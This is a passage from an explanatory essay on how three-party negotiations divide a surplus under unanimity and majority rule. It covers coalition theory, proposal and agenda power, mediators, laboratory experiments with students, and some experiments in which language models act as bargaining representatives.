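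Combined with Gamson's law, however, Riker's argument gives a more precise prediction. A large party would get 96.1 per cent of the ministries if it governed with the small party, but only 50 per cent if it governed with the other large one. Both large parties should therefore prefer the small party, which would always be in government and get 3.9 per cent. If each large party is equally likely to be its partner, the three parties can expect 48, 48 and 3.9 per cent of the ministries on average. These figures are close to their shares of the seats and far from the equal thirds that the Shapley value assigns.

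The small party seems to have little reason to accept this, because the large party in opposition could offer it 30 per cent and still keep 70. This conflict between bargaining theory and the observed shares is the paradox in the title of Warwick and Druckman's article.

*Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson's Law* (Cox, 2021) tries to resolve it by dropping the assumption that each party bargains as a single actor. In Cox's model, no actor has a structural advantage, and the negotiations include everyone who could deprive the coalition of its majority. If the coalition has exactly 51 members and needs 51 votes, any one of them could bring it down. If they bargain on equal terms, each gets 1/51 of the rewards, so the large party, with 49 members, gets 96.1 per cent. On this account, Gamson's law would still reflect coalition position, but that of individual members of parliament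 rather than whole parties.

Larger parties get more under Gamson's law, but this does not confirm the strength view, because seats are neither a fallback nor a skill. They bring a party ministries only if it gets into the government, so a party with 49 seats in opposition gets none.

### A, B and C when two votes are enough

None of these theories covers how A, B and C make offers. In the game with a random draw and a single offer, the proposer now needs only one other vote, so it makes its offer to whichever agent will accept the least.

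| Proposer | Vote it buys | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C's, for 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | C's, for 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | B's, for 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Average | | 33.3 | 36.7 | 30 |

Under unanimity, A, B and C averaged 50, 30 and 20 points. A's average is now 16.7 points lower because A is in the winning coalition only when it proposes. Neither B nor C wants to offer A 30 points for its vote when another agent will accept less. C is in every coalition but gets nothing for its vote because it accepts an offer of 0. B does best because it accepts less than A, so C chooses it as a partner, but C still has to offer it more than 0.

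The change is even clearer in each agent's average gain over its fallback payoff. Under unanimity, each agent gains 20 points. Under majority rule, A gains 3.3, B gains 26.7 and C gains 30, so the agents with the worst fallbacks gain the most.

If A's fallback falls from 30 to 5, C can win A's vote with fewer points than B's. When C proposes, it therefore gives A 5 points and keeps 95. A's average rises to 35, while B gets 33.3 and C gets 31.7. Under unanimity, the same loss would have cut A's average from 50 to 33.3.

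A could get this benefit without giving up its fallback. If it could bind itself to vote for any offer of at least 5 points, C would make it such an offer and A would again average 35. This commitment would help A by stopping it from holding out for more, whereas Schelling's house buyer gained by making himself unable to pay more.

A's average doesn't fall steadily as its fallback rises, though. With a fallback of 9, A would average 36.3 points, because C would still prefer A's vote to B's and would have to give A more points for it. Once A's fallback is above 10, C seeks B's vote instead, and A averages 33.3 however high its fallback goes. With a fallback of 40, A would therefore expect to lose 6.7 points by taking part, because the others can impose a deal on it.

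The same reasoning applies to commitments. Suppose C commits to rejecting anything below 15, as in the earlier example. A now buys B's vote for 10, but B still buys C's, since A's would cost 30. C's average rises from 30 to 35. If C demanded 31, B would turn to A, and C's average would return to 30. A tough stance can therefore benefit an agent under majority rule, but only while another agent still wants to buy its vote at that price.

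### When a better fallback hurts

Miller and colleagues show that this pattern is quite general, using a model that covers any number of players and allows further rounds. If the game that A, B and C play has a 50 per cent chance of another round after a rejection, an agent will vote for an offer only if it is at least as good as the average of its fallback and its expected share in a new round. That average is what the agent could expect if the offer were rejected.

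C then requires 19.5 points for its vote, B requires 22.1 and A requires 28.4. A and B still offer C the points it requires, and C still does the same for B. Since C now receives points for its vote, the expected shares become 26.8 for A, 34.2 for B and 38.9 for C, the reverse of the order of their fallbacks. A's expected share is less than the 30 points it would have had without negotiating.

Miller and colleagues prove that under unanimity the surplus is still shared equally on average, no matter how likely another round is, so a better fallback always helps. If the fallbacks add up to more than the sum available, the parties don't reach an agreement.

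When a deal needs fewer than all the votes, a player with a better fallback must still be offered at least as much for its vote as a player with a worse one. But the others are no more likely, and often less likely, to include it in the deal. From the player with the worst fallback to the player with the best, expected shares either fall or first rise and then fall, though they may level off at the end. When the fallbacks differ and all proposers make offers that pass, the player with the best fallback never has the highest expected share.

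This result applies to equilibria in which players use the same strategy in every round, so it leaves out grudges and rewards for past votes. It also holds only on average, since A gets all 100 points when it proposes in the single-round game.

The fear of exclusion can even make agents accept deals that are bad for everyone. In one of the paper's examples, restated in points, three players divide 100 points by majority vote, and each gets a fallback of 60 if the talks break down. After a rejected offer, the talks are equally likely to break down or go to another round. Each player expects 33.3 points from a new round and 60 from a breakdown, so it accepts any offer of at least 46.7. The proposer keeps 53.3 points, its partner gets 46.7 and the third player gets nothing, although all three would have been better off with no deal. The same game also has an equilibrium in which the players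 never agree.

Patience can similarly hurt a player. Miller and colleagues cite a result by Kawamori (2005) that, under majority rule, more patient players can expect smaller shares if all the players are patient enough. A patient player demands more for its vote, so others prefer to seek the votes of less patient players.

Miller and colleagues describe a model by Harstad (2010) in which voters in each district elect a representative to negotiate over a public project. A representative who is reluctant to change the status quo gets better terms if included in the majority, but one who favours the project is more likely to be included. Voters therefore tend to choose a reluctant representative when the project needs a large majority and an enthusiastic one when it needs a small majority. A principal might face the same choice when deciding how stubborn to make an AI agent.

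### When agents choose allies for other reasons

Political factors matter most when several agents would accept the same payment for their votes. If A, B and C had equal fallbacks, a proposer would have no financial reason to prefer one partner to another, so it might choose based on trust or past dealings.

Suppose all three agents have a fallback of 20 and the proposer makes a single offer under majority rule. The proposer gives one agent 20 for its vote and keeps 80, so each agent averages 33.3 if partners are chosen at random. But if B and C always choose each other, while A picks either of them with equal chance, B and C average 36.7 and A averages 26.7. B and C's slight preference for each other lowers A's average by 6.7 points, although A is no weaker than they are.

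With the original fallbacks, loyalty can require an agent to give up points, so a large difference in fallbacks can outweigh an alliance. When C proposes, it must offer 10 points for B's vote or 30 for A's, so it will choose A only if the alliance is worth at least 20 points to it. If it is, the averages become 43.3 for A, 33.3 for B and 23.3 for C. B would give up 30 points by choosing A over C.

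When offers are repeated, staying loyal to an ally can mean giving up points, even if the agents start out equal. Suppose all three have a fallback of 0 and a rejected offer leads to another round with a probability of 90 per cent. If B and C always choose each other, and A chooses either with equal chance, B and C can each expect 39.2 points and A only 21.6. A expects so little that it will accept an offer of 19.4 points, while B and C must offer each other 35.3. The alliance benefits both its members, yet whichever of them proposes could gain almost 16 points by making the offer to A instead. They would need trust, reputation or a binding agreement to offset that incentive.

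Political factors can also change coalition position. In the parliament with 49, 49 and 2 seats, suppose the small party refuses to govern with the first large party alone. Every possible government must then include the second large party, just as when it had 50 seats. Its Shapley value rises from 33.3 to 66.7, while those of the other two parties each fall to 16.7. The small party's refusal therefore weakens its bargaining position with the second large party.

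Shared aims are a special case because they may already be part of the payoffs. If two agents want the same airport site, their scores for the deal will reflect this, and they can support each other without trust. Shared aims count as a political factor only if the agents choose each other for reasons not reflected in their scores.

### Is this just bargaining strength under another name?

A defender of the strength view can object that a small party with offers from two large ones has a good alternative to each, and that negotiators would call this bargaining strength.

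The parliament example shows why the distinction is still useful. When one member moved between the large parties, the small party's Shapley value fell by half, though its seats, fallback and skill stayed the same. We could call this a loss of strength, but we had to know which coalitions could win to calculate the new value.

Counting alternative partners as part of an agent's fallback also causes a problem under majority rule. What C could get from A depends on what A could get from B, which depends on what B could get from C. When the three agents divide 100 points and no division is stable, their mutually consistent demands are 50 points each. All three are then equally strong, yet one gets nothing, and this broader idea of strength can't explain which one.

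But the coalition view must also account for individual traits. In the game with a single offer, A does better with a fallback of 5 than with one of 30, so its fallback affects the result. The characteristic function leaves this effect out because it doesn't specify how much each agent must be offered for its vote. The coalition view is more convincing as a claim that fallbacks work by changing whom the others choose than as a claim that fallbacks don't matter.

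Skill is harder to assign to one view. The players in these models know all the payoffs and make no mistakes, so none can negotiate better than the rest. A skilled agent might notice that it is demanding too large a share for its vote, or persuade one rival that the other is about to betray it. It would then get its share through the coalition it joined, but it would have joined that coalition because of its skill, so the result could support both views.

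The two views still differ on what happens if an agent's fallback improves while two votes are enough. The agent's share should rise if strength decides, but it may fall if coalitions decide, because the others now have a reason to choose a partner who would accept less. The views also differ on whether two equally strong agents should expect the same share.

These disagreements largely disappear when all three agents must agree, because no pair can make a deal without the third. The core then contains every division of the 100 points that gives A at least 30, B at least 10 and C at least 0.

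## The view that the rules decide

The answer so far has depended on how many votes a deal needs. A third view therefore starts with the rules of the negotiation, mainly the voting threshold and who has the right to propose. To predict how A, B and C will divide their 100 points, we would need to know these rules before considering the agents' strengths or alliances.

### The Baron–Ferejohn model

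The standard model comes from Baron and Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989). They argue that a legislature's decisions depend on its rules for who may make proposals and how members vote on them. In their model, a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a fixed sum. If enough members vote yes, the division takes effect. If not, another random draw picks the next proposer, and this continues until a proposal passes.

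In one example, three identical agents have no fallbacks and are equally likely to propose. Each has a discount factor of d, as in Rubinstein's model, and uses the same strategy in every round. Since the agents are identical and the first offer passes, each can expect a third of the total from any new round. A third received next round is worth d/3 now, so an agent votes for any offer of at least d/3.

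Under majority rule, the proposer buys one vote and keeps 1 − d/3. Under unanimity, it buys two and keeps 1 − 2d/3. With 100 points and a discount factor of 0.9, the agents receive:

| Votes needed | Proposer | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Three | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Under both rules, the proposer must offer an agent 30 points for its vote, but majority rule requires fewer votes. Before the proposer is drawn, each agent's expected share is 33.3 points under either rule. When the agents are identical, the threshold therefore changes how unequal the result is, but it doesn't give any agent a higher expected share than the others.

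Under majority rule, the proposer's share falls as the group grows but always stays above half. With 101 members and the same discount factor, the proposer keeps 55.4 points and 50 partners get 0.9 each. Under unanimity, it would keep 10.9.

When the agents are not identical, the threshold can determine whether patience raises or lowers an agent's share. Suppose one agent is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9, and the other two have 0.8. Under unanimity, the patient agent can expect 50 points and the others 25 each, because they must offer it 45 points for its vote, while it needs to offer each of them only 20. Under majority rule, the patient agent can expect 30.8 points and the others 34.6 each. The two less patient agents choose each other as partners about two times in three, and the patient agent ends up accepting no more points for its vote than they do.

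A proposer can keep 70 points only if it knows that 30 will win a vote. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) considers proposers who find it too hard to work out what would follow a rejection, so they think only about the current vote or assume the worst about the next round. Suppose such a proposer expects nothing after a rejection and thinks the least its partner will accept is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 points. Offering 30 points would succeed 30 per cent of the time and bring the proposer 21 points on average. Offering 50 would bring it 25, the highest average of any offer. So the proposer might split the points evenly with its partner, although the third agent would still get nothing.

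### When the agents know who proposes next

In the basic model, nobody knows who will make the next offer. Ali and colleagues' work on predictability shows that removing this uncertainty can give the first proposer everything under majority rule.

Suppose the three agents always learn one round ahead who will propose next. At least one of the two agents not proposing now then knows that it won't propose next either. If proposers always keep at least 70 points, this agent can expect at most 30 in the next round, which is worth 27 now. The current proposer can therefore win its vote by offering 27, and keep 73. But if proposers always keep at least 73, an offer of 24.3 is enough, and so on. The process stops only when the proposer keeps all 100 points.

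Differences in patience, tolerance for risk or voting weight don't change this result. It requires only that the agents can rule out as many possible next proposers as a deal needs votes. With three agents and majority rule, they have to rule out two, which they do as soon as they know who comes next. Under unanimity, they would have to rule out all three, which is impossible because somebody must make the next offer. If three equally patient agents took turns proposing in a fixed order and all had to agree, the first proposer would get 36.9 points and the others 33.2 and 29.9.

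Ali and colleagues argue that publishing a calendar of proposers, which sounds fair, may concentrate power. They don't claim that real proposers take everything. Power could become concentrated in the same way among negotiating AI agents if the software calls on them in an order they all know.

Letting the other agents amend an offer before the vote can reduce the proposer's advantage, as Squintani notes for the basic model in *Models of Elections*. But if the agents know who can propose the first amendment, the proposer may need to share the points only with that agent.

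### A single proposer

The right to propose matters most when one agent always has it. In the single-offer game between A, B and C, suppose only C may propose, although it has the worst fallback. Under unanimity, C gives A 30 points and B 10, and keeps 60. Under majority rule, it gives B 10 and A nothing, and keeps 90.

With a random draw, C averaged 20 points under unanimity and 30 under majority rule. Being the only proposer therefore gives C an extra 40 points under unanimity and an extra 60 under majority rule. To expect the same total of 60 points from a random draw under unanimity, C would need a fallback of 60. The three fallbacks would then add up to 100 and leave no surplus to divide.

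C's own fallback has no effect on its share when it makes the only offer. If that fallback rose from 0 to 20, C would still get 60 under unanimity and 90 under majority rule. To get its offer accepted, C has to match both of the other agents' fallbacks under unanimity, but only the lower one under majority rule.

We can also vary each agent's chance of proposing. Under unanimity, each agent gets at least its fallback, and these chances determine how the rest is divided, as with the unequal weights earlier. Under majority rule, chances of 50 per cent for A, 27.8 for B and 22.2 for C would give them average payoffs of 50, 30 and 20, which is the Nash solution.

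Kalandrakis proves a more general result for repeated offers when the parties get nothing without a deal. Whatever the voting rule and the players' patience, any division of expected shares can result from some choice of how often each player proposes. In one of his examples, one member of a committee of four has a veto, but all four can still expect equal shares if that member proposes a fifth of the time. Varying the players' patience can't always produce every division. If one of three players makes every proposal under majority rule, no levels of patience can reduce that player's expected share to zero.

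Kalandrakis writes that proposal power "trumps" the other sources of power, but he accepts that the voting rule still affects the shares if the chances of proposing stay the same. He also accepts that members with more votes often have more opportunities to propose. In the EU's Council of Ministers, however, small and large countries took equal turns in the presidency while their votes depended on population. The theorem therefore shows how much someone could change the shares by assigning proposal rights, but not how much those rights explain the shares in a typical committee.

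### Controlling the agenda

A sole proposer can gain even more if each offer that passes sets the fallback payoffs for the next round. Suppose C makes the offers in two rounds, and two votes are enough to pass one. C first offers 0 to A, 10 to B and 90 to itself. If this fails, C can make the same offer again and pass it with B's vote, so A expects nothing either way and votes yes. In the second round, A's fallback payoff is 0, so C can use A's vote to take all 100 points.

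A and B could have kept 30 and 10 points by rejecting both offers. But their alliance would have had to hold until the end, because C could still win B over with 10 points in the second round. Under unanimity, extra rounds would not help C, since neither A nor B would vote for less than its fallback.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that this kind of agenda control works under very general conditions. If nobody has a veto and the agents are dividing something, a sole proposer that can adapt each offer to the previous vote gets its favourite outcome. With majority rule, three rounds are enough. The voters foresee this, but each vote is a choice between the two later results it could lead to, rather than between the offer and the original fallback. In one example, all three voters like the final policy less than the one they started with.

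The proposer's power in this model depends on a deadline. If the group can always reconsider, the proposer has much less control, because no vote is final. When agents take turns proposing, a deadline can also make the last turn especially valuable. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo find that, under fairly general assumptions, whoever makes the final proposal has as much power as someone who controls the whole agenda.

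### Language models under both voting rules

These models mostly assume that agents foresee how the others will vote. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), Fuad Ali tested whether language models do.

In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 played three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own constituency. One of them, the agenda setter, made an opening offer, and the other two made counteroffers. The agenda setter then chose a final plan from a menu of eight, and all three voted. If the plan failed, each constituency received its fallback. In 12 games, the representatives' interests conflicted, and exactly one plan on each menu was better than the fallback for everyone. Ali ran each game under both voting rules. Each time, the agenda setter made two final offers, one after seeing only the plans the others had named and one after also seeing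 their messages, giving 24 final offers per rule.

Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each left one constituency worse off than its fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. A three-vote threshold would have blocked all 15 harmful deals if the offers and votes had stayed the same.

This supports the view that rules matter, but unanimity didn't work as the theory predicts. A proposer who expects a veto should offer the plan that benefits everyone. GPT-4.1 did so in only two of 24 cases under unanimity, and the other representatives never named that plan in their counteroffers. Unanimity protected the threatened constituency by making bad offers fail, and the group then usually reached no deal.

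The later experiments used another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and a menu of four plans. In one game, the payoffs were:

| Plan | Proposer | Threatened party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Plan the threatened party asked for | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |

The threatened party voted no, and everyone received the fallback. The proposer got 41 points when it could have offered a deal that gave it 57 and left the others better off too. The voting record would show only that the threatened party had blocked a deal, although it had asked for one that would have helped all three.

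Ali ran 60 such games under unanimity. In each game, the threatened party asked for a plan that benefited everyone. Two copies of the proposer then saw the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three yes votes, but only one copy saw how many constituencies would gain from each plan. Showing these counts raised the number of games that ended in a mutually beneficial deal from six to 31, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95 per cent interval 18.8 to 58.5).

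The voters never saw the counts. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the threatened party rejected all 83 that would have hurt it, so the failures came from the proposers. *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, by Miller and Vanberg, reports a different result in experiments with people, who were more likely to reject offers under unanimity than under majority rule.

The payoff table already contained everything the proposer needed to work out the counts. This suggests that skill at noticing which offers can pass may determine whether the agents share any surplus. But even with the counts, the proposer did only about as well as if it had chosen one of the four plans at random, which would have put a mutually beneficial deal to the vote half the time. Without the counts, it did much worse.

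The proposer didn't consistently use its position well either. With the counts, it offered the threatened party's preferred compromise 17 times and the one better for its own constituency 14 times. A proposer that maximised its own payoff would always have offered the second.

The experiments leave many common situations untested. One model played all three roles in each experiment, the menus were fixed, and a rejected final offer ended the game. In a longer negotiation, the proposer might have learned from the veto. Ali tested how the counts affected actual deals with only one model and only under unanimity. We can't tell whether the proposer used the counts to predict votes or simply chose a plan marked with a three. The comparison between voting rules covers only 12 conflict games, so it is better evidence that the threshold can matter than of how large its effect usually is.

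### When a mediator drafts the deal

A neutral mediator does not necessarily remove the proposer's advantage. If the agents can only accept or reject its draft, the mediator has the right to propose, and its method of drafting affects who benefits even though it has no stake in the points.

*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) describes a mediator for groups that write a document together. Each agent has an ideal text and starts in a coalition of its own. The mediator picks two coalitions and drafts a compromise between their texts, closer to the larger coalition's text. Members of both coalitions vote on whether to join a new coalition around the draft. The process ends when a coalition contains a majority of all the agents.

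The choice of coalitions can matter as much as the wording. In one example, three agents all prefer each other's texts to the status quo. The second and third agents' texts are 2 units apart, and the first agent's is 3 units from the second's and 5 from the third's. The mediator picks one agent at random and pairs it with the agent whose text is closest. The first agent therefore has only a one-in-three chance of being in the first pair, while the second is certain to be in it. Here the mediator pairs the second and third agents, both accept its draft, and the process ends before the first agent votes.

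Changing only the mediator's procedure can change the outcome for the same three agents. If the mediator picked two of them and split the points evenly, both would accept their 50 points. If every pair were equally likely, A, B and C would each average 33.3, and their different fallbacks would have no effect. If the mediator always started with B and C, A would get nothing. A mediator that proposed the Nash solution would get all three votes, even though two would be enough.

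Briman and colleagues also tested mediators in simulations where agents had to agree on a short sentence about global warming. Mediators that asked GPT-3.5 for ten drafts and picked the one closest to the weighted average needed about five rounds to reach a majority. One that asked for a single draft needed 7.5 rounds, and one that proposed random sentences needed 41.8. A good drafter can therefore save many rounds, but these figures don't measure whose views the final sentence favours.

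The simulations also assume that the mediator knows what each agent wants, with strategic lying left for later work. Suppose two agents want values of 40 and 60 on some scale, and the mediator proposes the midpoint. If the second agent claims to want 80, the midpoint moves from 50 to 60, which is what it wanted. The first agent may still accept if the status quo is bad enough.

An AI mediator may influence the terms without drafting a deal. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares AI and human mediators in disputes between buyers and sellers. The AI mediators suggested more trade-offs. When large joint gains were possible, sellers scored higher with AI mediators than with human ones, though this effect was only just statistically significant. *ProMediate* (2025), a test bed for AI mediators in multi-party negotiations, measures how much the parties' consensus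 changes. In its hard setting, a mediator designed to be socially intelligent produced a change of 10.65 per cent, compared with 7.01 per cent for a generic one. But a rise in consensus could mean that everyone moved or that one party gave way.

### Who chooses the rules?

A defender of the strength view can reply that if strong parties choose rules that suit them, strength still decides the outcome through those rules.

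In *Proposal power and majority rule in multilateral bargaining with costly recognition*, Yildirim (2007) studies a version of this in which agents compete for the right to propose. The more effort an agent puts in, the more likely it is to make the offer. Yildirim also applies this to mediation, where the party whose position is closest to the mediator's draft can count as the proposer. Parties may therefore hire experts to persuade the mediator.

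The result again depends on the voting rule. Under unanimity, agents with the same cost of effort compete equally hard, however patient they are. In the single-offer game, this is because proposing brings any agent the whole surplus of 60 points on top of its fallback. Under majority rule, proposing is worth 100 points to A, 95 on average to B and 90 to C. A has the most to gain because no other proposer will offer it points for its vote.

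In Yildirim's model, when a deal doesn't need every vote, more patient agents try harder to propose and do so more often, but they can still end up worse off than less patient agents. So strength can help an agent win the right to propose without giving it a larger share overall. An agent that can argue its case with less effort might have a more lasting advantage, which is one way a more capable AI model could benefit its principal.

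The agents may also disagree about the voting threshold. With a random draw, A does better under unanimity, while B and C do better under majority rule. If they settle this by majority vote, A loses even though it has the best fallback.

A's strength would help if A could refuse to take part. Suppose A's fallback is 40, which is more than it would expect to get under majority rule, and B and C can't produce the 100 points without it. B and C would then have to accept unanimity, which would give them averages of 26.7 and 16.7, more than they would get alone. But here the choice of rules needs A's consent. If B and C could adopt majority rule and bind A to the result, A's better fallback wouldn't help it get a different rule.

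## Are strong parties favoured or left out under majority rule? Evidence from human negotiations

If two of the three votes are enough to pass a deal, the strength view predicts that a good fallback raises A's share. The coalition view predicts that B and C will avoid A because it would demand too large a share for its vote. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which students divide real money in groups of three. People do tend to leave out the party with the best fallback, but that party loses less from this than the theory predicts.

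### The same fallbacks under two voting rules

Miller and colleagues ran their experiment with 240 students in Bilbao. Every game had a surplus of 40 tokens, but the individual fallbacks varied. Half the students played 30 games each under majority rule, and the other half played 30 under unanimity. After a rejected offer, there was a two-thirds chance of another round. Otherwise, talks broke down and everyone received their fallback. The researchers paid each student for one randomly chosen game, at 0.30 euros a token.

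The average payoffs in the games with unequal fallbacks, listed in the same order as the fallbacks, were:

| Fallbacks | Votes needed | Predicted payoffs | Actual payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | Three | 13, 33, 53 | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 |
| 0, 20, 40 | Two | 43, 34, 24 | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Three | 13, 13, 73 | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Two | 38, 38, 25 | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 |

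Players with a fallback of 60 averaged 58.7 tokens when all three players had to agree, but 28.5 when two votes were enough. This is the clearest evidence from human negotiations that the value of a good fallback depends on the voting threshold.

Under unanimity, players' payoffs rank in the order that the strength view predicts, but their gains over their fallbacks do not. Each player should have gained 13.3 tokens. In the games with fallbacks of 0, 20 and 40, the gains were 12.5, 7.0 and 4.2, so the weakest player gained the most. Players with a fallback of 60 finished slightly below it on average. When other players proposed, they offered these players only 51 tokens on average, and some accepted less than 60.

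Under majority rule, proposers usually left out the stronger of their two possible partners. When the partners had different fallbacks, 57 per cent of offers gave tokens only to the proposer and the partner with the lower fallback. About 10 per cent paired the proposer with the stronger partner, and most of the rest gave something to everyone. The share that left out the stronger partner rose to 71 per cent in the last ten games, as players gained experience.

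Yet the excluded players lost less than expected. With a fallback of 40, they averaged about 2 tokens less than the others, which was not statistically significant. With a fallback of 60, they averaged 4.6 tokens less, which was significant but well short of the predicted gap of about 13. Offers that included everyone helped them, and they took more when they proposed. Players with a fallback of 40 averaged 52.6 tokens in games where they made the first offer, compared with 44.4 for players with a fallback of 0. They also received the largest fallback if the talks broke down. Among games that ended in a deal, the disadvantage was also significant for players with a fallback of 40.

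The students offered their partners about 6 tokens less when their own fallback was 60 instead of 0, although in theory a proposer's fallback should hardly matter under majority rule. Miller and colleagues report a similar result from Diermeier and Gailmard's single-offer experiment, where proposers with better fallbacks demanded more and the others were more willing to accept. People may think that someone with a good fallback deserves more, even when it adds no leverage. If so, the strength view is partly right under majority rule, though not for the reason that bargaining theory gives.

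The strongest players would still have done much better without a negotiation, because they gave up a guaranteed 40 or 60 tokens for an average of about 30. Creditors who would do well out of a bankrupt company's liquidation can face a similar risk if a majority of the others prefers to reorganise the business. Miller and colleagues note that American bankruptcy law puts further conditions on reorganisation plans, which may help to protect these creditors.

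### Rejections under unanimity

Unanimity protected strong players, but many first offers failed. Under majority rule, between 77 and 79 per cent of first offers passed. Under unanimity, 46 per cent passed when the fallbacks were equal, 38 per cent when they were 0, 0 and 60, and 30 per cent when they were 0, 20 and 40.

Part of the explanation is that players lose less by rejecting an offer under unanimity. Miller and colleagues estimate that, in the games with equal fallbacks, a player could expect about 28 tokens after a rejection under majority rule and about 26 under unanimity. A partner who turned down 40 tokens under majority rule therefore gave up about 12, while one who turned down an equal three-way split under unanimity gave up only about 7. If people make fewer mistakes when they have more to lose, we would expect more failed offers under unanimity.

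Players with a fallback of 0 who cast the only vote against an offer still ended up much worse off on average than if they had accepted it. When a player with a fallback of 60 proposed to keep 70 tokens and give the others 15 each, the offer passed only 30 per cent of the time, although the predicted split of 82, 9 and 9 was much harsher on the others.

### Do extra votes bring a larger share?

Parties with many seats also look strong, even when the extra seats don't change which coalitions can win. In *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory*, Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2004) tested whether such extra votes bring a larger share. In their first experiment, three people divided $30 by majority rule. In some groups each person had 33 votes, and in others two people had 45 and the third had 9. Any two could form a majority in both cases, so the Baron–Ferejohn model gives the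 proposer two thirds of the money in each. Gamson's law instead gives a player with 45 votes 83.3 per cent in a coalition with the player with 9.

Proposers with 45 votes got about the same share as proposers in the equal groups, where experienced players averaged 55 per cent. Both theories overestimated the proposer's share, but Gamson's law was much further off and wrongly predicted that the extra votes would matter.

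Experienced players with 45 votes offered money to the small player 77 per cent of the time and to the other large player 47 per cent of the time (some offers included both). But in these groups players with fewer votes were less likely to propose, and a player who rarely proposes can expect less from another round. When all three had the same chance of proposing, the figures were 61 and 45 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant. This fits the Baron–Ferejohn model, in which the small player is a popular partner because it rarely proposes rather than because it has few votes.

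In the second experiment, three players divided $50 by naming their own demands in turn. Two players had two votes each and the third had one. Two players with a majority between them could close a deal once their demands fitted within the $50. Theory predicts that the first two players to make demands each get half, whatever their votes. Under Gamson's law, the one-vote player should instead get a third of the prize when included in a deal.

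When players kept all the money they won, those with one vote got about as much as those with two. The researchers then halved the take-home pay of players with two votes, as if each had to share with a party colleague. Equal take-home pay now required a two-to-one split in favour of the player with two votes. Among inexperienced players with one vote who got into a two-player coalition, 55 per cent now received a share closer to Gamson's law than to an equal split. The figure was 27 per cent among experienced players, and zero in their last five rounds.

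Proportional shares therefore appeared when they matched a simple idea of fairness and disappeared as players learned the game. Large parties may get proportional shares for similar reasons if they have to divide the rewards among many members. But fairness can't fully explain why the pattern is so stable in real governments, because its effect in the laboratory was temporary.

### What cabinet posts can show

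Parties in coalition governments divide cabinet posts nearly in proportion to their seats, which is the strongest field evidence against the idea that only coalition position matters. But Fréchette and colleagues point out that studies comparing parties' shares of posts and seats don't separate seats that change which coalitions can win from seats that don't.

The experimenters ran the same kind of regression on their own data and got results similar to those from real cabinets, even though Gamson's law had failed the direct tests. The similarity disappeared when they accounted for which partners the law says a party should choose. A close match between parties' shares of posts and seats is therefore weak evidence about how parties bargain, because a different process can produce the same match.

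They also describe earlier experiments with five voting blocs, in which this kind of regression could not clearly distinguish bargaining by offers of a whole division from bargaining by separate demands. *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2005) found that people's behaviour differed between these two procedures in the direction the theories predict, but by less than predicted. This only partly supports the view that the rules decide the outcome.

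Cabinet data are also limited as evidence on exclusion because they record only how governing parties divide posts. A large party could receive its full proportional share whenever it governs and still do badly because other parties usually govern without it.

Laboratory experiments make it easier to see whether people offer more to those whose votes they need. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* cites an experiment by Güth and van Damme (1998) in which one of two recipients could veto the proposer's offer and the other had no say. In this very simple case of coalition position, proposers readily recognised whose vote they needed. They directed their offers at the recipient with the veto, and the other got very little.

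### Why proposers get less than predicted

In most majority-rule experiments, proposers do better than their partners, but by much less than the Baron–Ferejohn model predicts. Baranski and Morton's *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* pools data from all such experiments through 2018 to estimate how group size, voting weights, discounting and communication affect the proposer's advantage.

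The shortfall comes largely from partners who refuse the small shares that in theory they should accept, according to Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003) in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*. People rejected low offers so often that proposers in these experiments could not have expected to earn much more by demanding a larger share.

In the same experiments, people voted according to their own share and paid almost no attention to what the worst-off player received, so the partners didn't necessarily want everyone to be equal. They would refuse a third of the money but accept half in a deal that left somebody else with nothing.

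Letting people talk has opposite effects on the proposer's share under the two voting rules. Miller and colleagues cite experiments by Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman in which communication raised that share under majority rule, because possible partners competed to be included. Under unanimity, where nobody had to compete for a place, communication lowered the proposer's share, made the divisions more equal and eliminated the costly delays. The students in Bilbao communicated only through offers and votes, so their failed offers may overstate how often unanimity fails when negotiators can talk.

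### Equal splits in harder games

*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* tests whether people can still find the partner who will accept the smallest share when doing so takes more steps of reasoning. In its experiments, groups of three students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of California at Irvine divided a prize by majority rule, with one, two or three rounds before the talks ended. Caltech students have higher average scores on standardised mathematics tests, so comparing students from the two universities gives a rough idea of how much analytical skill matters.

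In the single-round game, the proposer and one other player had fallbacks of 5 per cent of the prize, and the third player had a fallback of 90 per cent. At Caltech, 86 per cent of offers paired the proposer with the other 5 per cent player, and none paired the proposer with the 90 per cent player. At Irvine, 68 per cent of offers included only two players, and nearly all of those left out the 90 per cent player. At both universities, almost all of the remaining offers included all three players.

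The two-round game reverses which partner should accept the smaller share. The first and second proposers have fallbacks of 5, and the third player again has 90. If the first offer fails, the second proposer can win the first proposer's vote by offering 5 and keep 95, leaving the third player with nothing. The third player should therefore accept almost anything in the first round, while the second proposer has good reason to refuse.

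Most Caltech students worked this out, and only 12 per cent of their offers to form a pair went to the second proposer. At Irvine, about 65 per cent did. The Irvine students seem to have judged the other players by their fallbacks, although the order of proposals mattered more.

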